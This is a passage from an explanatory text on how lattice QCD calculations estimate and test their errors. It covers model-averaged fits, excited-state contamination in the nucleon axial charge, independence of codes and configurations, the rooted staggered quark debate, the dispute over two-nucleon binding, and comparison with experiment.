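Combining these choices gave the 2020 analysis about 500,000 extrapolations. In 2024 BMW split most of the time range into three windows, with 198 options for each and 256 variations common to all three. It used every combination, for a total of 256 × 198³, or about two billion, fits.

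Each fit gets a weight,

w = exp[−½(χ² + 2n_par − n_data)].

Here χ² measures how far the curve lies from the points, in units of their errors, n_par is the number of parameters, and n_data is the number of points. An extra parameter is worth including only if it lowers χ² by more than 2. The last term keeps a fit from gaining weight merely because it uses fewer points, since it multiplies the weight by e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, for each point left out.

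BMW then draws a bell curve for every fit, centred on that fit's answer and as wide as its statistical error, and adds the curves in proportion to their weights. The result is the median of the combined distribution. The total error comes from the range that holds the middle 68 per cent, or from half the range that holds the middle 95 per cent if that is larger. The combined distribution is wide partly because each curve has its own width, which is the statistical error, and partly because the curves have different centres, which is the systematic error.

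The method can be tried on the example. Add a fourth simulation at a = 0.048, give every point an error of 0.1, and let the points lie exactly on the true curve. Three of the possible fits are:

| Fit | Value at a = 0 | χ² | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all four points | 99.53 | 8.9 | 1% |
| Straight line, three finest points | 99.78 | 0.2 | 59% |
| Curve with a⁴ term, all four points | 100.00 | 0.0 | 40% |

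The weighted average is 99.86, with a statistical error of 0.15 and a systematic error of 0.11, or 0.19 in total. The most heavily weighted fit has the wrong form, because the data are not precise enough to distinguish a gentle curve from a line. The error bar still covers the true value because the average also includes the fit with the right form.

### What the spread of fits can miss

Suppose nobody had thought of the a⁴ term. Only the two straight-line fits would remain, with a weighted average of 99.77. Leaving out the correct fit lowers the systematic error to 0.04, even though the answer is now 0.23 too low. The statistical error of 0.12 partly covers this discrepancy, but more samples would shrink that error without correcting the answer.

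In 2020, BMW put the error on the entire light-quark contribution at 4.7. When Boccaletti and colleagues applied the group's 2024 method without its new finest grid, the error on the long-distance part alone was 5.7. They describe the 2024 analysis as more conservative because it drops the coarsest grid and includes a⁶ terms, whereas the 2020 fits stopped at a⁴. So an error bar depends on which fits a group is willing to consider as well as on the data.

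The weights also only rank the fits against each other, so they would still add up to 100 per cent if every fit were poor. As a safeguard, BMW reports how many of its fits have a P-value of at least 0.1, meaning that a correct curve would fit this badly or worse at least one time in ten. For most quantities the great majority do, but for the long-distance part of the strange-quark contribution only 31 per cent do. This poses little risk to the total, because that part is 16.89 out of 715 and the most heavily weighted fits may well be among the good ones.

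Comparing two results also requires a judgement about which errors are independent. The 2024 result was 7.6 higher than the 2020 one. The uncertainty on this difference is 5.2 if some of the systematic errors in the two calculations are unrelated and 4.5 if they are fully correlated, so the shift is 1.5 or 1.7 standard deviations, which is unremarkable either way. Part of the shift came from the choice of how to bring in the length scale. Reanalysing the 2020 data with a different, equally legitimate method raised the light-quark contribution by about 4.0, nearly as much as the whole systematic error of 5.0 that BMW had given its 2020 result.

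Peer review of the 2024 paper found two assumptions that the fits had shared. The first was that extrapolations could use the mass differences between the copies of the pion in place of a². Critics questioned this, and BMW replaced those fits with the formula above. The second concerned the mass of the Ω baryon. The operator (the combination of quark fields) that creates an Ω in a simulation also creates pairs of other particles, such as a Ξ baryon and a kaon, which can distort the measured mass. BMW had varied the operator, the time range and the extrapolation over 8,640 fits, but none of them allowed for such pairs. Boccaletti and colleagues now write that all calculations based on the Ω have a systematic error "of unknown size" from this source. Other groups that use the Ω have the same problem, so their agreement with BMW could not have ruled it out.

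In this case the problem had only a small effect. The pion's decay rate gave a length scale of 0.17264 ± 0.00048 fm, and the Ω had given 0.17245 ± 0.00051 fm. Together, all the changes made during the review raised the HVP by 1.0 and its uncertainty by 0.1. But the old budget had no entry for the problem, and more computing would not have added one. A reader identified it because they knew of a similar difficulty with protons and neutrons.

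### The nucleon axial charge

That difficulty had misled researchers for years in calculations of the axial charge, g_A, which measures how strongly the spin of a nucleon (a proton or neutron) couples to the weak force. The axial charge helps to set the neutron's lifetime, and its measured value is about 1.275, with an uncertainty near 0.001. Lattice QCD results kept coming out too low, often by around 10 per cent, even though the test had looked easy because it involves only a single nucleon at rest.

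To compute g_A, a program creates a nucleon, lets the weak current act on it after a time τ, and removes it at time t. But no simple combination of quark fields creates a pure nucleon. It also produces heavier states with the same quantum numbers, for example a nucleon with an extra pion or two. If the lightest of these has an extra energy Δ, its contribution dies away exponentially with time. After dividing by the same correlation without the current, the leading terms are

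R(t, τ) ≈ g_A + b[exp(−Δτ) + exp(−Δ(t − τ))],

where b depends on how the program creates the nucleon. Physicists call the second term excited-state contamination. It is smallest halfway, at τ = t/2.

Suppose Δ is 500 MeV, b is −0.2, g_A is 1.275 and t is 1 fm. R is then 1.162 at the midpoint and changes by less than 0.004 between τ = 0.4 and 0.6 fm. A plot of R against τ looks flat in the middle, which is usually a sign that the heavier states have died away, but the flat stretch is 9 per cent too low. Varying the ends of the fitted range within that stretch barely changes the answer, so the systematic error estimated this way is tiny.

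A longer t would reduce the contamination, but the noise grows too quickly. Relative to the signal, it grows roughly as exp[(m_N − 3m_π/2)t], where m_N and m_π are the nucleon and pion masses. Increasing t from 1 fm to 1.5 fm makes the relative noise about 6.5 times as large, so the group would need about 42 times as many samples for the same precision. In the example, the longer t would only halve the contamination, and R would still be 1.215. Many groups therefore worked at separations of around 1 fm.

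Small boxes added further error. In 2008 Takeshi Yamazaki and co-workers compared boxes 1.8 and 2.7 fm wide, at a pion mass of 330 MeV (more than twice the real value). They found that box size affected g_A more than the pion mass did. After correcting for box size, they obtained 1.20, with a statistical error of 0.06 and a systematic error of 0.04.

Both effects tended to push the answer down, and groups that used similar time separations and boxes shared them. Because the errors were correlated, the agreement among the low results was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Without a measured value to compare with, the field might have averaged the results and quoted an even smaller uncertainty.

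Groups now compute R at several values of t and include at least one excited state in the fit. Another remedy is to sum R over all τ. The sum grows in proportion to t with slope g_A, and the contamination of the slope falls as exp(−Δt) instead of exp(−Δt/2). At t = 1 fm in the example, these factors are 0.08 and 0.28. Stefano Capitani and co-workers used this method in 2012 and found 1.223, with a statistical error of 0.063 and a systematic error of up to 0.060. Their result agreed with experiment, but the errors were large enough to make agreement fairly easy.

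With pions at their real mass in a box 6 fm wide, the lightest nucleon-plus-pion states lie only about 270 MeV above the nucleon, with many more just above them. Even a fit that includes one excited state may treat all of these as a single state with too large a gap, and so underestimate how long the excited-state contamination lasts. The usual operators should couple only weakly to these states, but the strength of that coupling also needs checking.

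The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), which rates and averages published lattice results, has separate quality criteria for nucleon quantities and discusses the control of excited states at length. *FLAG Review 2024* (Aoki, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives an average g_A of 1.263 ± 0.010 for simulations that include up, down, strange and charm quarks, and 1.265 ± 0.020 for those without charm. The measured value of about 1.275 is higher than both, by 1.2 times the error of the first average and half the error of the second.

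## Agreement between independent codes and methods

Separate groups can agree on a wrong answer when their methods have the same weaknesses, as the low results for the axial charge showed. How strongly agreement supports a result depends on what the second group did differently.

| What the second group changes | Errors this can reveal | Errors both results can still share |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Mistakes in the fits, a badly chosen time range | Anything wrong with the data |
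| The code, on the same configurations | Programming errors in the measurements | Faulty sampling, chance fluctuations, too small a box |
| The configurations | Faulty or unlucky sampling | An unsound rule for putting quarks on the grid |
| The discretisation | An unsound rule, a poor continuum extrapolation | A flawed way of extracting the quantity, such as one that lets excited states through |
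| The whole method | Hidden assumptions in either method | Wrong physical inputs, mistakes in theory that both methods use |

A group that makes one of the later changes may not have made the earlier ones. For example, it can generate new configurations with a new discretisation but still extract its answer in the same way as everyone else. Its agreement with the others is then no evidence that the extraction method is sound.

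### Shared codes and shared configurations

Few groups write a lattice program from scratch. Chroma, which grew out of a US software project, and Grid, which began in Edinburgh, handle several kinds of quark. The MILC code specialises in staggered quarks (the kind BMW uses), and openQCD specialises in Wilson quarks. All four are public. Chroma and MILC can both call QUDA, a public library that solves the quark equations on graphics processors.

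The simplest way to test two codes against each other is to have them read the same stored configuration. One common file format records the average plaquette alongside the links, so any program can recompute it and compare. Developers also give two programs the same configuration and the same source, then compare the resulting quark fields number by number. After allowing for different conventions, the fields should differ only by rounding. Long sampling runs are harder to compare because the trajectories are chaotic and soon diverge, so developers can only check that the averages agree within their statistical errors.

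These tests work only as far as the codes are really separate. If Chroma and MILC both pass their equations to QUDA, their agreement does not test QUDA. (The library has its own tests, which compare its output with a slow, plain version of the same operation on an ordinary processor.)

Sharing configurations limits independence more severely. Generating them takes so much computing that many groups use ensembles made by someone else. Sharpe (2006), in *Rooted staggered fermions*, describes how widely physicists used the staggered ensembles of the MILC collaboration. Some groups even used these configurations to compute the properties of domain-wall quarks, a quite different discretisation. Such a result is only a partly independent check on staggered quarks, because every configuration it used was generated with them.

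Sharing configurations can also be useful when two methods disagree, because running both on the same configurations rules out the ensemble as the cause. Bulava, Clark and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,490 configurations in *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass*, to settle a dispute described below.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Computer scientists have measured how independent programs are when different people write them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on multiversion programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and the programs then vote on each output. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

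In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without consulting each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the 241 true-or-false values in each output with those from another, thoroughly tested program.

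Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The average group of three, counted as failing whenever two or more of its programs failed, failed on about 37, a nineteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one.

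Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for such coincidences the year before. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. One program then fails with probability ⟨θ⟩, the average over all inputs, and two fail together with probability

⟨θ²⟩ = ⟨θ⟩² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, even if their programmers never communicated, whereas they would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent.

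Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop multiversion programming, and others objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They thought the students had received too little guidance and the programs too little testing before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption, statistical independence, on one application, and had never claimed that voting was useless. With Susan Brilliant, they also traced the failures to particular faults. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made unrelated mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs. The three concluded that writing the versions in different programming languages would probably not have helped much. A later experiment with 20 programs from four universities again found more coincident failures than independence would predict.

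The critics' objections concern how large the effect would be among professionals, and they give little support to the assumption of independence. In lattice QCD, a hard step in the calculation, such as removing excited states, corresponds to a hard input.

### Why different discretisations must agree

Changing the discretisation is a strong test because theory predicts what should happen. At distances much longer than the lattice spacing, a lattice theory behaves like a continuous one with the action

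S = S_QCD + a S₁ + a² S₂ + …

Davies and colleagues explain this expansion, which is due to Kurt Symanzik. S₁, S₂ and so on contain every term that the symmetries of the grid allow, with coefficients that differ from one discretisation to another. Gauge invariance and the other symmetries restrict the few terms without a factor of a to those of QCD itself, with some value for the coupling and for each quark mass. Universality means that once physicists have tuned these values to match the real world, all remaining differences vanish as a goes to zero.

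Suppose that one discretisation gives 100 − 300a² for some quantity and another gives 100 + 200a², with the lattice spacing a in femtometres. At 0.09 fm the results are 97.6 and 101.6, about 4 apart. At 0.045 fm they are 99.4 and 100.4, about 1 apart. If the gap instead levelled off at a nonzero value as a shrank, at least one of the two discretisations would not have QCD as its continuum limit.

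The common discretisations have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to agree by accident. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that no simple discretisation can both avoid surplus quarks and keep chiral symmetry, the symmetry that lets massless left-handed and right-handed quarks transform separately. Wilson's discretisation gives the 15 surplus quarks a mass proportional to 1/a, which removes them in the continuum limit but breaks the symmetry. Staggered quarks keep part of the symmetry and are fast to simulate, but they leave four copies of each quark. Domain-wall quarks are placed on a grid with a fictitious fifth dimension, with left-handed quarks on one face and right-handed quarks on the opposite face. They break the symmetry only slightly but require much more computation.

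Sharpe calls universality the foundation of the field and notes that, for QCD, it has strong support from perturbation theory and numerical tests but no rigorous proof. The argument for universality also requires a local action, one that couples only fields that are close together. Staggered quarks, as physicists use them in practice, violate this condition.

### The fourth root

Physicists call the four copies of a staggered quark "tastes". To get one quark instead of four, programs take the fourth root of the determinant that represents the quarks in the sampling weight. In the continuum limit the four tastes are identical, so the determinant is

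det D = (det D₁)⁴,

where D₁ describes a single quark, and the fourth root is exactly what one wants. On a real grid the tastes differ slightly. If they contributed factors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the root would be 0.9975, an average that belongs to none of them. Programs take the root at finite spacing, before the continuum limit, and the dispute was over whether the limit is then still QCD.

Claude Bernard, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir showed that the rooted theory cannot be an ordinary local theory of one quark. Sharpe retells their proof by contradiction. Suppose that the fourth root equals det D₁ for some local D₁, times a factor that can be absorbed into the gluon action. Raising both sides to the fourth power would then turn the original staggered theory into a theory of four identical quarks, which has 15 equally light pions. But the staggered theory has one lightest pion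 and 14 heavier ones, and the mass differences vanish only as a² goes to zero. The assumption is therefore false, and the rooted theory is non-local at any nonzero lattice spacing. It can be right only if the non-locality disappears in the continuum limit.

Sharpe judged the method "ugly", meaning that it has the correct limit but produces unphysical effects on the way there. The alternatives were "good", with the correct limit and no complications, and "bad", with the wrong limit. A bad method would not be an approximation whose error one could estimate, and any success would be luck.

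Michael Creutz argued that rooting gives the wrong form for the 't Hooft vertex, an interaction that gluon fields with topological charge produce and that involves every kind of quark at once. *Why rooting fails* (Creutz 2007) argues that the chiral symmetry surviving on the grid treats two of the tastes as right-handed and two as left-handed. On this argument, the root averages over both kinds, and the symmetry then prevents the vertex from taking its correct form. In *The author replies* (2007), Creutz accepted that rooted quarks describe many processes quite accurately, as long as the vertex plays no major role in them. On this view, most numerical successes did not test his objection.

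Bernard, Golterman, Shamir and Sharpe answered Creutz's objections in *'t Hooft vertices, partial quenching, and rooted staggered QCD* (2007). They argued that a taste's handedness is defined only relative to a chosen symmetry, and that all four tastes have the same handedness under the symmetry that matters for the vertex. They also offered as a counterexample a theory with four exact copies of a correctly formulated quark, where taking the fourth root of the determinant is correct by construction. Most of Creutz's objections would apply to this theory too, so they would reject rooting even where it is known to be correct.

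Creutz (2008), in *Comment on "'t Hooft vertices, partial quenching, and rooted staggered QCD"*, rejected the comparison. He argued that the unwanted contributions cancel for exact copies but not for staggered tastes, because the tastes are not equivalent. In his view, treating the two theories as the same assumes what the four authors needed to show.

Golterman, in *QCD with rooted staggered fermions* (2008), considered every version of Creutz's arguments refuted, but added that this did not prove rooting correct. In support of rooting, *Renormalization-group blocking the fourth root of the staggered determinant* reports a proof for quarks that do not interact. For interacting quarks there are only arguments, based on following the theory from short to long distances, that the non-locality shrinks with the lattice spacing.

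*Full nonperturbative QCD simulations with 2+1 flavors of improved staggered quarks* (2009), which defends rooting, accepts Creutz's point about negative quark masses. The rooted theory depends only on the size of the mass, so it cannot directly describe effects that depend on the sign. At non-zero matter density, the determinant becomes complex and its fourth root is ambiguous. Neither problem affects ordinary calculations with positive quark masses and zero matter density.

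Most lattice theorists now accept rooting for such calculations. Davies and colleagues judge that theory and numerical evidence support it, provided physicists take the continuum limit before making the quarks very light. Rooting has not been proved valid, so the best safeguard is to compute the same quantity with a different lattice formulation of quarks, on configurations generated without staggered quarks, as groups have done for the muon's magnetic moment.

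### Do two heavy nucleons bind?

The second dispute was over numerical results. For more than a decade, lattice groups disagreed about how two nucleons (protons or neutrons) would behave if quarks were heavier, which nobody can measure. At the quarks' actual masses, a proton and a neutron are held together by only 2.2 MeV in the deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, and two neutrons do not bind at all.

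The usual method is to compute the energy of two nucleons in a box and convert it, using Lüscher's formula, into information about how they scatter. But the force between the nucleons changes the total energy by only about 0.1 per cent. The lowest excited states, in which the nucleons move relative to each other, lie just 20 to 50 MeV higher. Bulava and colleagues estimate that these states take 4 to 10 fm of time to die away, but noise overwhelms the signal at about 2 fm.

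*Bound state of two-nucleon systems in quenched lattice QCD* (2011) reported that both pairs bind at a pion mass of 800 MeV, about six times the real value. ("Quenched" means the simulation left out the quark determinant.) The paper used two source operators and also analysed a 2×2 matrix of correlations. It described a bound pair of neutrons as odd from an experimental point of view, but suggested that the binding would disappear for lighter quarks. The NPLQCD collaboration, based mainly in the United States, also found bound states in simulations that included the determinant.

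HAL QCD, a Japanese collaboration, disagreed. *Nuclear physics from QCD on lattice* (2015) reports that the collaboration's method gave no two-nucleon bound state at any of five pion masses from 469 to 1,171 MeV. The collaboration measures how the correlation depends on the distance between the nucleons, derives a potential from this, and solves an equation like Schrödinger's to see whether the nucleons bind. The excited states that cause trouble for the usual method obey the same equation, so the collaboration doesn't need to wait for them to die away. But it truncates an expansion of the potential, and nobody has a reliable way to bound the resulting error.

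Many physicists blamed HAL QCD's truncation for the disagreement. In *Are two nucleons bound in lattice QCD for heavy quark masses?* (2017), Iritani, Aoki and colleagues argued instead that the energies used as evidence for the bound states failed consistency tests based on Lüscher's formula. Silas Beane, Martin Savage and co-workers replied in *Comment on "Are two nucleons bound in lattice QCD for heavy quark masses?"* (2017) that their results passed every test. They also pointed out that three independent groups had found bound states at about this pion mass.

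An effective theory, a simplified theory of nucleons without quarks, provided further support. Theorists fitted it to the lattice energies of systems of two and three nucleons at a pion mass of 800 MeV, and it then correctly predicted the lattice energy of helium-4. Aoki (2025), in *Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD*, concludes that such theories can be used to check whether lattice results are consistent with each other, but not whether they are correct.

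In 2023 André Walker-Loud sorted all the known results by how they created the nucleons. As Aoki recounts, the calculations that found deeply bound states had used "hexaquark" sources, which put six quarks at a single point. The calculations that found none had used sources spread out in space, and three groups, including NPLQCD, had done such calculations with Lüscher's formula. So the choice of source mattered, rather than the choice between Lüscher's formula and a potential. Walker-Loud concluded of the bound-state results, "I believe the old results are wrong (including those I was involved with)".

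#### How a false level can appear

A hexaquark calculation created the six quarks at one point but removed them with a different operator, which gave each nucleon a definite momentum. The correlation between two operators has the form

C(t) ∝ exp(−E₀t) [1 + A₁exp(−Δ₁t) + A₂exp(−Δ₂t) + …],

where E₀ is the lowest energy and the Δs are the extra energies of the excited states. If the two operators are the same, every A is positive, and the apparent energy (the rate at which C falls) approaches E₀ steadily from above. If they differ, some As can be negative, and the apparent energy can dip below E₀ and stay there.

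Bulava and colleagues showed that this could explain the published data. They assumed that nothing was bound and chose the coefficients A to match one of the old curves. The first two gaps are 0.025 and 0.05 in units of the inverse lattice spacing, and the first two coefficients are −1.048 and 0.413. Two more terms fade quickly. The apparent energy is then too low, in the same units, by 0.0155 at t = 10, 0.0171 at t = 15 and 0.0159 at t = 20. With realistic noise, this looks like the constant energy of a state bound by more than 20 MeV at the old calculations' lattice spacing of 0.145 fm. Even at t = 50, or about 7 fm, half the error remains. They present this as an illustration of what could have happened, not as proof that it did.

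The remedy is to use many operators at both ends. Physicists can then use the resulting matrix of correlations to find combinations of operators that each isolate one energy level. *A variational study of two-nucleon systems with lattice QCD* (2021) applied this method at a pion mass of 806 MeV with a larger set of operators than earlier work, but reached no firm conclusion because it used only one box size and one lattice spacing.

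Bulava and colleagues then tried the rival methods on one ensemble, at a pion mass of 714 MeV. The matrix method excluded a bound deuteron by more than five standard deviations and a bound neutron pair by 2.5 to 3. Adding a hexaquark operator produced a new level high in the spectrum and left the low ones unchanged. The HAL QCD method, which only the HAL QCD collaboration had used before, also gave no bound states. The two methods still gave slightly different scattering results, perhaps because of discretisation errors that only calculations at further lattice spacings could reveal.

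#### What the data can exclude

In January 2026 NPLQCD returned to the question with 16,368 configurations and over 20 million sources. *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of multi-hadron systems* (Detmold, Grebe et al., 2026) reports that the matrix method and the hexaquark source gave energies that differed by far more than five standard deviations on the same data. Both approaches had passed their own consistency checks, so at least one set of checks had failed to detect a wrong answer.

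One limit that does not depend on trusting the operators resembles the residual test for linear equations. It measures how far an approximate state is from an exact one, and guarantees that some true energy lies within a certain distance of the estimate. The companion letter, *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of hadron masses and scattering phase shifts* (2026), reports a statistical error of 0.02 per cent of the energy for the deuteron. The guaranteed range is 0.5 per cent, which is wider than the gap of about 0.3 per cent between neighbouring levels. Assuming that no level is missing narrows the range to 0.1 per cent.

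To see whether their analysis could be missing an energy level, the group invented two sets of energies. The first had no bound state. The second was the same, except that they split the lowest level into two, one of them bound. They added noise like that in the real data and analysed both sets with all their methods. The results were practically identical, and the matrix method missed the bound state in the second set. Only far more data than they had could separate the two cases.

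The real data were similarly ambiguous. One fit to a 3×3 matrix of correlations gave no bound state. Another gave one, under the assumption that the hexaquark operator shared no excited states with one of the two-nucleon operators. Both fits described the data well, and which did better depended on how one counted the parameters. Bulava and colleagues had already called an earlier version of this assumption contrived, because in their tests small, realistic changes to it removed the hexaquark source's advantage.

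So the case against deeply bound pairs is strong but conditional. Several kinds of spread-out source agree with the potential method, and there is a plausible explanation for the old results. The 2026 analysis found no evidence for a bound state about 15 MeV deep, though its limits could in principle have confirmed one, and it did not exclude one. The five standard deviations account for noise but not for the chance that every operator missed a level.

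More recent work has moved to lighter quarks, where the results can be compared with nature. *Two-nucleon systems at mπ ≈ 292 MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) found that neither of the two nucleon pairs it studied binds at that pion mass, though both come close. In *Quark-mass dependence of two-nucleon scattering*, Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues (2026) reported results at pion masses of about 280 and 200 MeV. They extracted the energies with two independent strategies, converted them to scattering amplitudes with two formalisms, and included the differences between the results in their error estimate.

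They then combined these results with the measured values at the real pion mass of about 140 MeV, using two versions of an effective theory. As the pion mass rises, the deuteron becomes unbound at 213 ± 13 MeV in one version and at 228 ± 13 MeV in the other. Their simulation at 200 MeV should therefore have shown a bound deuteron. The simulation's central value is slightly on the unbound side, but only 1.3 standard deviations from the borderline. Both new ensembles have the same lattice spacing, 0.064 fm, so the group could not yet extrapolate to the continuum. It names discretisation as the main remaining uncertainty.

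## Comparison with measured quantities

Comparison with experiment is the most independent check on a lattice calculation, because two lattice groups can make the same mistake, but an experiment is unlikely to have an error that matches it. Only measured quantities can be checked this way, but agreement on those also supports the results for unmeasured ones. Researchers calculate many quantities from one set of configurations, so all of them depend on the same sampling program, discretisation, lattice spacing and quark masses. If the results for the measured quantities agree with experiment, an error common to all the quantities cannot be large.

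### Measurements spent on inputs

QCD does not predict its own parameters. Kronfeld (2012), in *Twenty-first Century Lattice Gauge Theory*, counts one coupling, one mass for each kind of quark, and an angle. Experiments on the neutron limit the angle to less than 10⁻¹¹, so groups can set it to zero. They set each of the other parameters by making the calculation reproduce one measured value. Those values cannot then test the calculation, because it matches them by construction.

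A group chooses the coupling, which determines the lattice spacing, and then works out what that spacing is. Suppose the program gives the Ω baryon a mass of 0.720 and the nucleon a mass of 0.404, both in units of the inverse spacing. The measured Ω mass is 1,672 MeV, and an inverse femtometre corresponds to 197.3 MeV, so the spacing is 0.720 × 197.3/1,672 = 0.085 fm. The nucleon's mass is then (0.404/0.720) × 1,672 = 938 MeV. The measured nucleon mass was not used to set the spacing, so the group can test its result against the measured value of 939 MeV.

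Groups fix the quark masses in a similar way, by adjusting them until certain mesons have their measured masses. They usually use the pion for the up and down quarks and the kaon for the strange quark, because the square of the kaon's mass is roughly proportional to the strange quark's mass.

A good particle for setting the scale has a mass that is easy to compute, well measured and insensitive to the light quarks, and it does not decay through the strong force. In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009) found that both the Ω and the Ξ baryon qualify, and ran their analysis once with each. Every choice must lead to the same physics in the continuum limit. In their Particle Data Group review, Davies and colleagues call this "a highly non-trivial check" of the method and of QCD.

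As an intermediate step, many groups express results in terms of a length such as r₁, defined by the force between two very heavy quarks. A program can compute r₁ in units of the lattice spacing precisely and with little computing time, but no experiment measures it. Somebody must first work out its value in femtometres from other quantities, and any error in that value carries over into every result that uses it.

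### The quenched approximation

For most of the field's first three decades, many groups saved computing time with the quenched approximation, which leaves out the quark determinant. This removes the sea quarks, the quark-antiquark pairs that continually appear and vanish inside a particle, and keeps only the valence quarks, which determine what kind of particle it is.

The quenched approximation seemed to work rather well. In 1994 Butler and co-workers published the masses of seven hadrons (particles made of quarks), calculated on a computer called GF11. The masses agreed with experiment to within 6 per cent, with estimated errors of 1 to 9 per cent. In *CP-PACS Result for the Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*, an early report from a Japanese collaboration, Aoki, Boyd and colleagues took it as established that the quenched masses were right to within 5 to 10 per cent, and set out to find where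 they were wrong.

CP-PACS had built its own computer, and used four lattice spacings from about 0.1 to 0.05 fm in boxes about 3 fm wide. This reduced the statistical errors to between 1 and 3 per cent. *Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum* (Aoki, Boyd and colleagues) gives the full results, which appear below beside the masses from BMW's later calculation, which included sea quarks. All figures are in MeV. The quenched errors are statistical only, while BMW's also include systematic errors.

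| Particle | Measured | Quenched, kaon as input | Quenched, φ meson as input | BMW, Ξ as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaon | 498 | input | 553 ± 10 | input |
| K* meson | 896 | 858 ± 9 | 889 ± 3 | 906 ± 15 |
| Nucleon | 940 | 878 ± 25 | 878 ± 25 | 936 ± 33 |
| Λ baryon | 1,116 | 1,019 ± 20 | 1,060 ± 13 | 1,114 ± 16 |
| Ξ baryon | 1,315 | 1,201 ± 17 | 1,288 ± 8 | input |
| Ω baryon | 1,672 | 1,561 ± 24 | 1,647 ± 10 | 1,676 ± 25 |

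When the kaon mass was used to set the strange quark's mass, the calculated Ξ mass was 9 per cent too low, nearly seven standard errors from experiment. Using the φ meson mass instead improved most of the baryon masses but made the kaon 11 per cent too heavy. The first method gave a strange-quark mass of 115 MeV, and the second gave 143 MeV. According to the review *Hadron spectroscopy from lattice QCD*, no single strange-quark mass reproduces the masses of all the strange hadrons.

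The rough agreement was real, but it hid an error that nobody could control. A group can make its grid finer or its box larger and watch the answer change, but it can't adjust the quenched approximation in the same way. More computing only made the results of the wrong theory more precise. An error of 10 per cent on masses also didn't limit the error in anything else. Even the earlier agreement was partly luck, since with the kaon as input Butler's group had found an Ω a few per cent too heavy, while CP-PACS found one too light.

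The choice of inputs had also hidden part of the error. Davies, Follana and colleagues (2003) report in *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* that quenched results were off by as much as 10 to 15 per cent, or 20 to 30 per cent when they tuned the parameters to other measurements. Two ways of setting the lattice spacing gave values of the strong coupling ten standard deviations apart. Such a conflict shows that something is wrong before anyone looks at an output.

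### Sea quarks restored

In that 2003 paper, four collaborations (HPQCD, UKQCD, MILC and Fermilab Lattice) included sea quarks of the three light kinds in their calculations. They used five measurements to set the theory's parameters: the masses of the pion, the kaon, the D_s meson (a charm quark and a strange antiquark) and the Υ (a bottom quark and its antiquark), and the difference in mass between the Υ and its first excited state. With no parameters left to adjust, they then computed nine other quantities, among them the decay rates of the pion and kaon and several mass differences between heavy mesons. All nine agreed with experiment within errors of 3 per cent or less.

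"High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment" compared nine quantities with measurement, all of them "gold-plated", meaning that they involve at most one hadron before and after any decay, and only hadrons that are stable or nearly so. This restriction was fair and openly stated, but it makes the agreement weak evidence about other quantities. The nucleon mass was not among the nine because its extrapolation to light quarks was not yet under control. Only three of the nine results used more than one lattice spacing. The sea quarks were rooted staggered quarks, so the agreement was also evidence for rooting, though only for quantities of this kind.

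BMW's 2008 calculation used Wilson-type quarks, so it did not depend on rooting. Its inputs were the masses of the pion, the kaon and either the Ξ or the Ω. The group ran simulations at three lattice spacings, from 0.125 to 0.065 fm, with pions as light as 190 MeV, and extrapolated to the real pion mass. None of the nine masses it computed with the Ξ as input differed from the measured value by more than about 1.1 times its error.

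Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. The error on the Λ is 1.4 per cent, so a deviation as large as the quenched one, 9 per cent, would have stood out. The nucleon's error is 3.6 per cent, large enough that the quenched value of 878 MeV lies within two of BMW's standard errors. The error on the Δ baryon, at 1,248 ± 115 MeV, is so large that almost any reasonable result would have agreed.

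Later tests are more stringent. *Unveiling the Strong Interaction origin of Baryon Masses with Lattice QCD* (2024) reports masses of baryons, including those with charm quarks, within 1 per cent of experiment. The neutron is only about 1.3 MeV, or 0.14 per cent, heavier than the proton, and Borsanyi and Durr (2014) calculated this difference to an accuracy of 0.3 MeV in *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference*. They had to simulate electromagnetism and give the up and down quarks different masses, and the 2003 and 2008 comparisons could not test either of these effects.

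### Results published before the measurement

In all these cases the group already knew the measured value when it began. Experimental physicists had long asked for predictions, and around 2004 and 2005 lattice theorists made several. Kronfeld's *Predictions with lattice QCD* describes three.

One comparison concerned the decay of a D meson into a kaon, a lepton and a neutrino. The decay rate depends on a function called a form factor, which varies with the momentum the lepton and neutrino carry off. Experimenters had measured the form factor's overall size while the lattice results were still preliminary, but its shape was poorly known. The lattice calculation of the shape appeared two months before data from the FOCUS experiment, and the two agreed within errors of several per cent. The Belle experiment later confirmed both the shape and the size.

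Lattice theorists also predicted the mass of the B_c meson, which consists of a bottom quark and a charm quark. In November 2004 they posted a value of 6,304 MeV, with an error of 12 MeV and a further allowance of up to 18 MeV upwards. Soon afterwards the CDF experiment announced 6,287 ± 5 MeV. The two values agree within 0.3 per cent, but most of the predicted mass was an input. The program computed only how far the B_c lies above the average of the well-measured masses of the corresponding charm and bottom mesons. That average is about 6,264 MeV, so the actual prediction was about 40 MeV, and the measurement gave 23. The difference is 1.3 standard deviations, which is still a success, but a more modest one than the 0.3 per cent suggests.

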